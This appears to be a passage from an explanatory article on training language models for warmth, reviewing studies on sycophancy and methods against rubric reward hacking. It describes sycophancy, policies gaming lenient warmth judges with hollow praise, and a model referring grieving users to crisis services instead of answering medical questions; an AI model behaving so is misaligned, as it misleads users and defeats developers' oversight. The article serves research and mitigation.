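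Refusals also complicate the comparison. The researchers excluded them from the scores for every question set except Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. On MedQA, their software found 633 refusals from the original Llama-70B and 50 from its warm version. The warm model may have attempted difficult questions that the original declined, which would raise its error rate. This can't explain much of the result for GPT-4o, whose two versions refused 40 and 35 times.

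The study doesn't show what happens when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on a warmth rubric. Its models learned to imitate a fixed set of examples, whereas reinforcement learning keeps rewarding whatever scores highest. Such training could therefore make a model more sycophantic than those in the study, or less so if the rubric also penalised errors. Ibrahim and colleagues say that other ways of inducing warmth may not have the same effects, and that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. They add that messages combining emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare.

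### A dispute about the cause

None of these controls included a model trained on the original ShareGPT responses with their tone unchanged. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* made that comparison in 2026. The study trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each of several versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, including one with the original responses and one with warm rewrites.

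Training on the original responses lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm rewrites. On the three question sets for which both studies report accuracy (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), scores fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points with the original responses and 5.9 with the warm rewrites. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to distribution shift, meaning that the training data differed too much from the tests. ShareGPT contains long conversations on many subjects, while the tests consist mostly of single questions.

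This seriously challenges the *Nature* study, but the two experiments may have measured different kinds of damage. In the 2026 experiment, training on the original responses cut a DeepSeek model's GSM8K score from 82% to 55%, whereas the warm models in the *Nature* study lost little or nothing on GSM8K. The 2026 experiment used about ten times as many conversations, and its training seems to have harmed the models more broadly, which could have hidden a smaller effect of tone.

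The test formats also differed, with the 2026 experiment using multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA and Ibrahim and colleagues collecting free-text answers. A model could choose the right option from a list but soften or abandon that answer in conversation. That would fit the *Nature* study's own results, in which most warm models kept their MMLU scores.

The 2026 sycophancy test also could not have shown a large increase in sycophancy from warmth training, because the Llama model avoided the sycophantic option only 3.7% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on warm responses, the figure was 3.6%.

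The same paper also contains evidence that prompting a model to be warm, without any training, can reduce its accuracy. When the researchers gave Llama-8B the warm system prompt from the *Nature* study, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 and 2 points on those tests. But on GSM8K, the prompt raised Llama-8B's score from 39% to 65%, possibly because such detailed instructions helped a weak model organise its reasoning.

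Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than either title suggests. Asking or training a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the model and the test. Fine-tuning on poorly matched conversations can also reduce accuracy, whatever their tone.

The studies also differ on how users' emotions affect models. The 2026 study added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after 1,664 test questions, and tested four fine-tuned models and two that were not fine-tuned. With these remarks, all six became more honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, so emotion doesn't simply make models more agreeable.

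Medical reasoning got worse, though, in five of the six. The untrained Llama-8B's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed emotional users to crisis services instead of answering their questions. A bereaved user who asks about St John's wort could get a sympathetic referral without learning that the combination is dangerous.

### Attempts to get both

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. They say it is still an open question whether either method would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

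The easiest approach is to prompt the model for both warmth and accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* compared a minimal prompt that forbids emotional language, an "accuracy first" prompt that allows warmth only if it doesn't compromise correctness, and the *Nature* study's prompt, which asks for warmth throughout. GPT-4o rated the models' empathy on mental-health questions from 1 to 5.

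| Model and prompt | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, minimal | 82.0% | 75.6% | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 85.3% | 76.6% | 3.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, warm throughout | 80.9% | 73.2% | 4.34 |
| Llama-8B, minimal | 74.3% | 55.0% | 3.47 |
| Llama-8B, accuracy first | 79.9% | 58.6% | 3.78 |
| Llama-8B, warm throughout | 57.9% | 42.6% | 4.67 |

With the accuracy-first prompt, both models were more accurate and more empathetic than with the minimal one, so the two qualities can improve together, at least from a cold starting point. But the gain in empathy was small compared with the gain from the fully warm prompt. Both models also remained highly sycophantic on the separate multiple-choice test, where Llama-8B with the accuracy-first prompt chose the sycophantic option 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%.

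The researchers also tried training data that matched the tests more closely. They had GPT-4o write two sets of responses to 4,803 prompts from ten datasets. One set was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, logic and legal questions, firm for prompts that invite sycophancy, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

After training on the warm set, all three models stayed within 3 percentage points of their original scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Accuracy may have stayed stable partly because the tone changed so little. On the mental-health questions, the judge model's empathy ratings rose only slightly for Llama (+0.14) and DeepSeek (+0.09), and fell for Qwen (−0.39). On another set of questions, however, several empathy scorers ranked the warm-trained model above the original and the varied-tone model in 17 of 18 comparisons.

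Honesty under pressure fell in all three warm-trained models, from 50% to 27% for Llama, 31% to 22% for Qwen and 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. A developer who tracked only warmth and factual accuracy would have missed this. The models trained with varied tones did better than the warm-trained ones, at 42%, 51% and 62%. But GPT-4o wrote their training responses separately instead of rewriting the warm ones, so the two sets may have differed in content as well as tone.

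Choosing a tone by subject is also difficult when a message covers more than one subject. In the running example, someone in mourning asks a medical question and seeks agreement. The researchers assigned tones to whole datasets and acknowledge that real messages often mix these needs.

Their experiment closest to rubric training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for empathy and additional terms for length and response quality. Empathy improved, while factual recall and honesty about beliefs got worse. This was one training run on one small Qwen model, so it's only weak evidence of what happens when a policy maximises such a score. Still, the result is consistent with the *Nature* study, even though the reward included response quality.

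Another approach tries to separate warmth from sycophancy inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, averaged the activations for examples that showed a trait and for examples that didn't. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

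steering vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. But if the vectors for warmth and sycophancy point in similar directions, changing one trait also changes the other.

Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model by 2026, initially scored 85% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Steering against sycophancy lowered it to 46%, but warmth fell to 26.5%. When the researchers also added the warmth vector in the usual way, warmth rose only to 30%. Their new method, which gives each trait its own coordinate so that the two interfere less, raised warmth to 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5%. This improved on ordinary steering, but the model was still much less warm than before steering.

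Steering towards warmth alone raised warmth to 66% and left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5%. Ogasawara and colleagues note that sycophancy was already near its ceiling, so the result doesn't show that warmth is harmless. They had language models write the warmth examples. If those examples tended to agree with the user as well as sound kind, some of the overlap between warmth and sycophancy would have come from the data.

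It's unclear how much of the link is unavoidable. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites research in which the agreeableness of a model's persona correlated with its sycophancy at up to 0.87. It also cites an argument that sycophancy consists of several components that researchers can change separately. If so, a developer might be able to stop a model from agreeing with false beliefs without making it less kind.

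### When users like being agreed with

Users' approval can hide this kind of damage. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

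The tests before release had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it decided to release the update based on the other results.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawal as a sign that the trade-off they measured already affects real products. The episode supports their result only loosely, because OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and feedback signals, not training for warmth. But the measurement problem was similar, in that users' approval was probably genuine and OpenAI wasn't measuring the quality that had got worse.

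A few months later, OpenAI received the opposite complaint, that GPT-5 was too formal. In August 2025 it announced that it was making the model warmer through small touches such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no more sycophancy than with GPT-5's previous personality. In November it introduced GPT-5.1 Instant as warmer by default. The August result suggests that a modest increase in warmth need not make a model more sycophantic. But OpenAI didn't describe the tests in the announcement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they included users who were sad or held false beliefs.

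Research suggests that users' ratings are a poor safeguard because users prefer sycophantic models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that eleven chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is a relative increase, so if people had affirmed 40% of the actions, the chatbots would have affirmed about 60%. In the paper's experiments, participants who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still preferred the sycophantic models and trusted them more.

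A developer who validates a warmth score only against users' ratings could therefore find excellent agreement and still miss the harm.

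## Keeping the score tied to the quality during training

Training on a warmth score can go wrong if the rubric is incomplete, the judge model scores responses too generously, or the score doesn't measure other qualities such as accuracy. Developers have tried different remedies for each problem, but rarely on warmth.

### Banning habits that earn easy points

The simplest way to repair a rubric is to forbid the habit the policy has learned. Moonshot AI did this for its open-weight model Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025). For requests with no answer key, such as creative writing, the model wrote several responses and, as the critic, compared them in pairs against written criteria.

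The critic had three core criteria. "Clarity and relevance" favours short, direct answers. "Conversational fluency and engagement" covers natural dialogue, including an empathetic tone where appropriate. "Objective and grounded interaction" penalises unwarranted flattery and remarks about the user's question, and favours respectful but neutral replies.

Moonshot added bans on opening a response with a compliment to the user or the question, and on explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. Rubicon's defence rubric targets much the same habits and gives responses that show them a score of zero. Kimi K2's critic is less strict because it can weigh most of its rules against its own judgement.

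The ban on opening praise, like Rubicon's rule, would catch response D but miss the later compliment in response B, although the core criterion against flattery might catch that. The ban also covers "Good question!", which is very close to a phrase OpenAI added to GPT-5 to make it warmer. Developers evidently disagree about whether such phrases are warm or just a way to earn points.

Moonshot concedes that its criteria may favour confident answers even when the truth is uncertain, because the criteria reward a single clear answer and the rules discourage hedges such as "I might be wrong". The published bans don't mention hedging, so the critic may apply them more broadly than their wording suggests. A confident answer could harm a grieving user who asks whether they will always feel this way, because an honest reply can't be certain.

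Moonshot credits the self-critique system as a whole with better creative writing and a better understanding of what users want, so it's unclear how much the bans contributed. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about fixed rules. They trained a small Qwen model on about 9,000 prompts from real conversations and measured how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred its responses to GPT-4.1's. With an ordinary rubric, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Two fixed, general criteria against gaming delayed the decline until after about step 220.

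### Revising the rubric during training

Li and colleagues propose CARE, a method that revises the rubric as the policy changes. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good response, called an anchor, to each prompt. At each training step, a judge model compares the anchor with the policy's highest-scoring response, the one most likely to have exploited the rubric.

If the judge model finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any later response that violates the prohibition scores zero. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the response be a script, and the policy wrote Python code. CARE then added a requirement that the script be a broadcast or announcement. If the judge model finds no exploit, it identifies the most important difference in quality between the two responses and turns it into a stricter criterion.

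CARE was the only method tested whose win rate kept improving over all 300 steps, ending at 47%. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge model's decisions about exploits when it had an anchor, but only 67.1% when it didn't. CARE requires a strong model's response to every prompt, checks on those responses, and extra judge-model calls throughout training.

The CARE result that comes closest to measuring tone is from FollowBench, a test of instruction following, where CARE scored 94.7% on requests for a particular style. The untrained model scored 48.0% and ordinary rubric training reached 91.0%, so CARE itself added only 3.7 points. It is also easier to check whether a response follows a requested style than whether it sounds sincere.

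For a warmth rubric, the anchor could be a condolence from an experienced bereavement counsellor. Comparing it with response D might lead the judge model to add "responds to something specific the user said" to the rubric. But if GPT-4.1 wrote the anchor and it contained hollow praise too, the judge model might treat D's praise as normal.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for exploits before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method in which one language model tries to write a bad response that meets every criterion in the rubric. A separate quality judge confirms that the response has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the software accepts the revision only if the bad response loses points and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

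In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks because the rubric checks only the city's name. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the strongest rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing complete responses. The number of criteria barely grew, so longer checklists don't explain the gain.

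The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. But many of its margins over the best rival were small, and GPT-4.1 judged the results.

Responses B and D already work as attacks on the crude warmth rubric, since both earn full marks. An attacker could write many more, such as a reply that acknowledges the death and then tells the user to cheer up. The process takes several rounds of model calls per rubric, but the developer runs it only once, before training. The main risk is that the quality judge might not flag hollow praise as a defect. In these experiments, one Gemini model served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so it could have missed the same problem in all four roles.

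### Making the judge model look for evidence

A well-written criterion doesn't help if the judge model gives credit to responses that don't meet it. *MetaRubric* took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion, deleted the information or action the criterion required, and scored them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. A developer could test a warmth judge the same way by deleting the sentence that offers support and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

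The proposed remedy has the judge model give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Suppose a criterion requires a reply to mention how recent the death was, and the reply says only "I can hear how much you're carrying". The judge model might give it too high a score for satisfaction, such as 0.8, but if it gives 0 for coverage, the credit is 0. Averaging the scores would still give the reply some credit.

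MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria between stages of training. It accepts a rewrite only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement has kept its meaning. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor requirement from outweighing a major one.

On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. But other versions of the training algorithm produced most of that gain, and MetaRubric beat the best of them by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. With a single training run per setting, such small differences could be due to chance.

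When the researchers trained a new 4-billion-parameter model with the final rubric from the start, the model scored 9.0% on the accuracy part of a difficult set of health conversations. The full method, which revises the rubric during training, scored 13.0%, and ordinary GRPO scored 10.6%. This suggests that developers can't get the benefit of those revisions by reusing the finished rubric.

All these tests were medical. It is easy to check whether a response includes a named fact or an offer to help, but much harder to check whether it is sincere, because there is no particular sentence to look for.

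### Using stronger judges, several judges or none

A stronger judge model is the most direct remedy for lenient scoring. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it reduced exploitation and preserved more of the gain from training, but stronger judges are more expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is why they used Sonnet only for periodic checks.

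A developer could instead require two judge models from different companies to agree before giving credit. This helps when the judges make different mistakes. But Li and colleagues cite research that found reward models trained on the same data share errors that averaging can't remove.

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, removed the judge from training. They made two copies of a model and gave the rubric to only one, the teacher. The other copy, the student, wrote a response from the prompt alone. Training then moved the student's probability for each next token towards the teacher's. The method trains on the same difference in probabilities that the self-internalisation gap uses for monitoring.

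Averaged over four models and two tests per field, self-distillation raised scores by 6.1 percentage points in medicine and 4.9 in science. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5, so the two methods performed about equally. Each medical GRPO run needed about a million judge calls, while self-distillation needed none. With a stronger judge, GRPO did better in some settings.

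With this method, the student can't exploit a judge's errors during training because there is no judge. The method doesn't correct the rubric, though, so if a warmth rubric rewards hollow compliments, the student will still learn to write them.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout makes each criterion a less reliable source of points. At each training step, the software randomly hides a fraction of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the score from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all responses to the same prompt so that the comparison is fair. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

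Hiding criteria mainly adds noise to the reward, and adds the most when a reply's advantage depends on one criterion. On average, it doesn't change which responses training favours. Suppose one reply leads the group average by 3 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 1.5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the second 0.87. A reply that is better in several ways therefore gets a steadier reward than one that relies on a single trick. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

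Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on prompts from outside the training data and tracked four quantities:

- the reference score, from Claude Sonnet 4.6;
- the gap between the training judge's score and the reference score;
- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected;
- the full-rubric score on the training prompts, which would reveal whether dropout had simply slowed learning.

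The table gives the averages for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model late in training, between steps 400 and 600, as percentages or percentage points.

| Quantity | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half hidden | Science, full rubric | Science, about half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim fraction | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
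| Score on training prompts | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout improved the reference score without much effect on the training score, and it needed no extra judge calls. It slowed the reference score's decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with about half the rubric hidden. In medicine, hiding about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none.

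The medical gains are less certain than the science ones. Yang and colleagues ran only one dropout setting twice, with a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, and the late reference scores were 26.2 and 23.1. Training the same model with the full rubric gave 23.2, so only one of the two runs shows a benefit from dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same phrase and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. This could matter for warmth, because rubrics often include several differently worded criteria for whether a reply is understanding, validating and caring.

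Few criteria can be hidden in a short warmth rubric. If a rubric has four criteria and at least three must remain, the software can hide only one at a time, whereas the medical rubrics had about 30 criteria on average. The evidence that hiding criteria improves tone is also weak. In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model and about half the criteria hidden, the share of communication criteria that the reference judge accepted rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%, while the share of clinical criteria it accepted rose from 50.2% to 54.1%.

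### Requiring accuracy as well as warmth

A better warmth rubric or judge would still give response B a high score, because B is warm. The developer needs a separate accuracy score and a rule for combining it with the warmth score.

Suppose accuracy is 1 for a reply with the correct warning, 0 for one with dangerous advice, and 0.5 for one that contains nothing false but omits the warning. A weighted sum is:

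total = w × warmth + (1 − w) × accuracy

A minimum threshold instead gives a total of 0 to any reply with accuracy below a cutoff, which is 0.8 in this example. Any other reply keeps its warmth score. The warmth scores below come from the four-criterion rubric.

| Response | Warmth | Accuracy | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.75 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warm, accurate | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
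| B: warm, wrongly agreeing | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| C: accurate, curt | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| D: praise, nearly empty | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

With equal weights, the dangerous response, B, ranks last, but the empty response, D, narrowly beats the correct warning in C. B overtakes C once warmth has more than about 56% of the weight. At 75%, B scores above the group average of 0.72, so GRPO would make B more likely and strongly discourage C. Having A in the group doesn't prevent this, because training can reinforce several responses at once.

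In general, extra warmth can make up for an error whenever:

w × warmth gained > (1 − w) × accuracy lost

Two replies can differ by at most 1 point in warmth. If every serious error lowers accuracy by at least 0.5 points, a warmth weight below one third prevents warmth from making up for the error. But the accuracy score might penalise errors less. If it measured the share of true sentences, B might lose only 0.3 points for its one dangerous sentence, and the warmth weight would have to stay below about 23%.

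With the threshold, B's total is 0 however warm it is. The level matters, though, because at 0.5 D would pass and beat C by a wide margin. A threshold also gives no extra reward for accuracy above it, and if every candidate fails, all the totals are 0 and GRPO learns nothing from them. Mistakes by the accuracy judge have a larger effect too, since scoring A at 0.7 would reduce its total from 1.00 to 0.

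The nearest experimental evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who compared two ways of enforcing CARE's prohibitions. In a version of the method that only repaired exploits, giving violations a score of zero led to better results than averaging them with the other criteria, with scores of 82.9 and 80.8 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions. They conclude that averaging lets a policy compensate for a violation by doing well elsewhere. The experiment didn't combine warmth with accuracy, but averaging those two scores would allow the same kind of compensation.

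### Checking the policy and deciding when to stop

A developer can stop training before the policy gets worse if they can tell when that happens. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run with the full rubric, the reference score peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score on the same test prompts kept rising. A fixed difference between the two judges' scores can't produce this pattern, because the scores would then rise and fall together.

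A simple rule would be to test the policy every 20 steps, stop after five consecutive results below the best reference score, and return to the best checkpoint. If the score had stayed below its peak, this rule would have ended the medical run around step 340 instead of step 600. Stopping early may also make dropout less necessary. In medicine, the best reference score was 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with about half of it hidden, so dropout helped mainly after the peak.

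The held-out judge must stay out of training, or the policy can learn its errors too. Choosing a checkpoint by its score is also a mild form of best-of-n selection. With 30 checkpoints, the best score is probably slightly inflated by luck, so the developer should confirm it on new prompts.

For warmth, human readers should do some of these checks. A developer could show them pairs of replies, one from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint, without saying which is which, and ask which seems warmer. If readers truly preferred the late replies 57% of the time, a test with 400 independent comparisons would detect this about 80% of the time. If the warmth score had risen steeply but readers showed no preference, returning to the earlier checkpoint would be sensible.

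Developers should also ask readers separately whether a reply seems sincere, since gushing praise might win if readers compare replies only on warmth. Pharmacists or other experts should check the advice. These ratings are too slow and expensive for every training step, but developers could collect them at a few checkpoints and before release.

### Whether each remedy is just another proxy

Most of these remedies add another imperfect measure. CARE relies on anchors from GPT-4.1, RubricArmor on a quality judge, and an accuracy threshold on an accuracy score. A sceptic could argue that the policy will eventually learn to exploit the new measure too, so the developer will have the same problem with a more complicated setup.

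Several measures are harder to exploit than one if their errors are independent. Suppose a judge model wrongly accepts 30% of hollow replies. If a second judge has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently, both accept only 9%, so the policy has fewer chances to find a hollow reply that earns full credit. If the two judges make exactly the same mistakes, both still accept 30%, and the second judge adds no protection.

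Requiring both judges to accept a reply also means rejecting more sincere ones. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of sincere replies, the two together can reject almost 10%. Training could still find the 9% of replies that get past both judges and make them common.

Shared errors are a serious concern when scoring warmth, because the judge models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested came from three different companies but shared a bias towards flattery. Different kinds of checks are more likely to have different errors. A phrase search can find repeated compliments, a drug reference can show what is wrong with B's advice, and a bereaved reader may notice that D doesn't mention their situation.

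The objection is a good reason not to rely on one more judge model, but the remedies can still help. CARE's decisions improved greatly when the judge model had an anchor to compare with, even though the anchor was imperfect. Softened selection, which favors high-scoring responses less strongly, can also limit the damage from an error that every judge shares.

Moonshot and Rubicon's developers applied their bans directly to tone, but neither measured how much the bans alone changed how warm readers found the replies. The experiments with CARE and RubricArmor covered general requests, and those with MetaRubric, Rubric Dropout and self-distillation covered medicine or science. None of these experiments measured whether readers found the trained model's replies warmer. A direct test would train two models on the same warmth rubric, one with a remedy and one without, and have readers compare their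 replies blind while experts check the advice.
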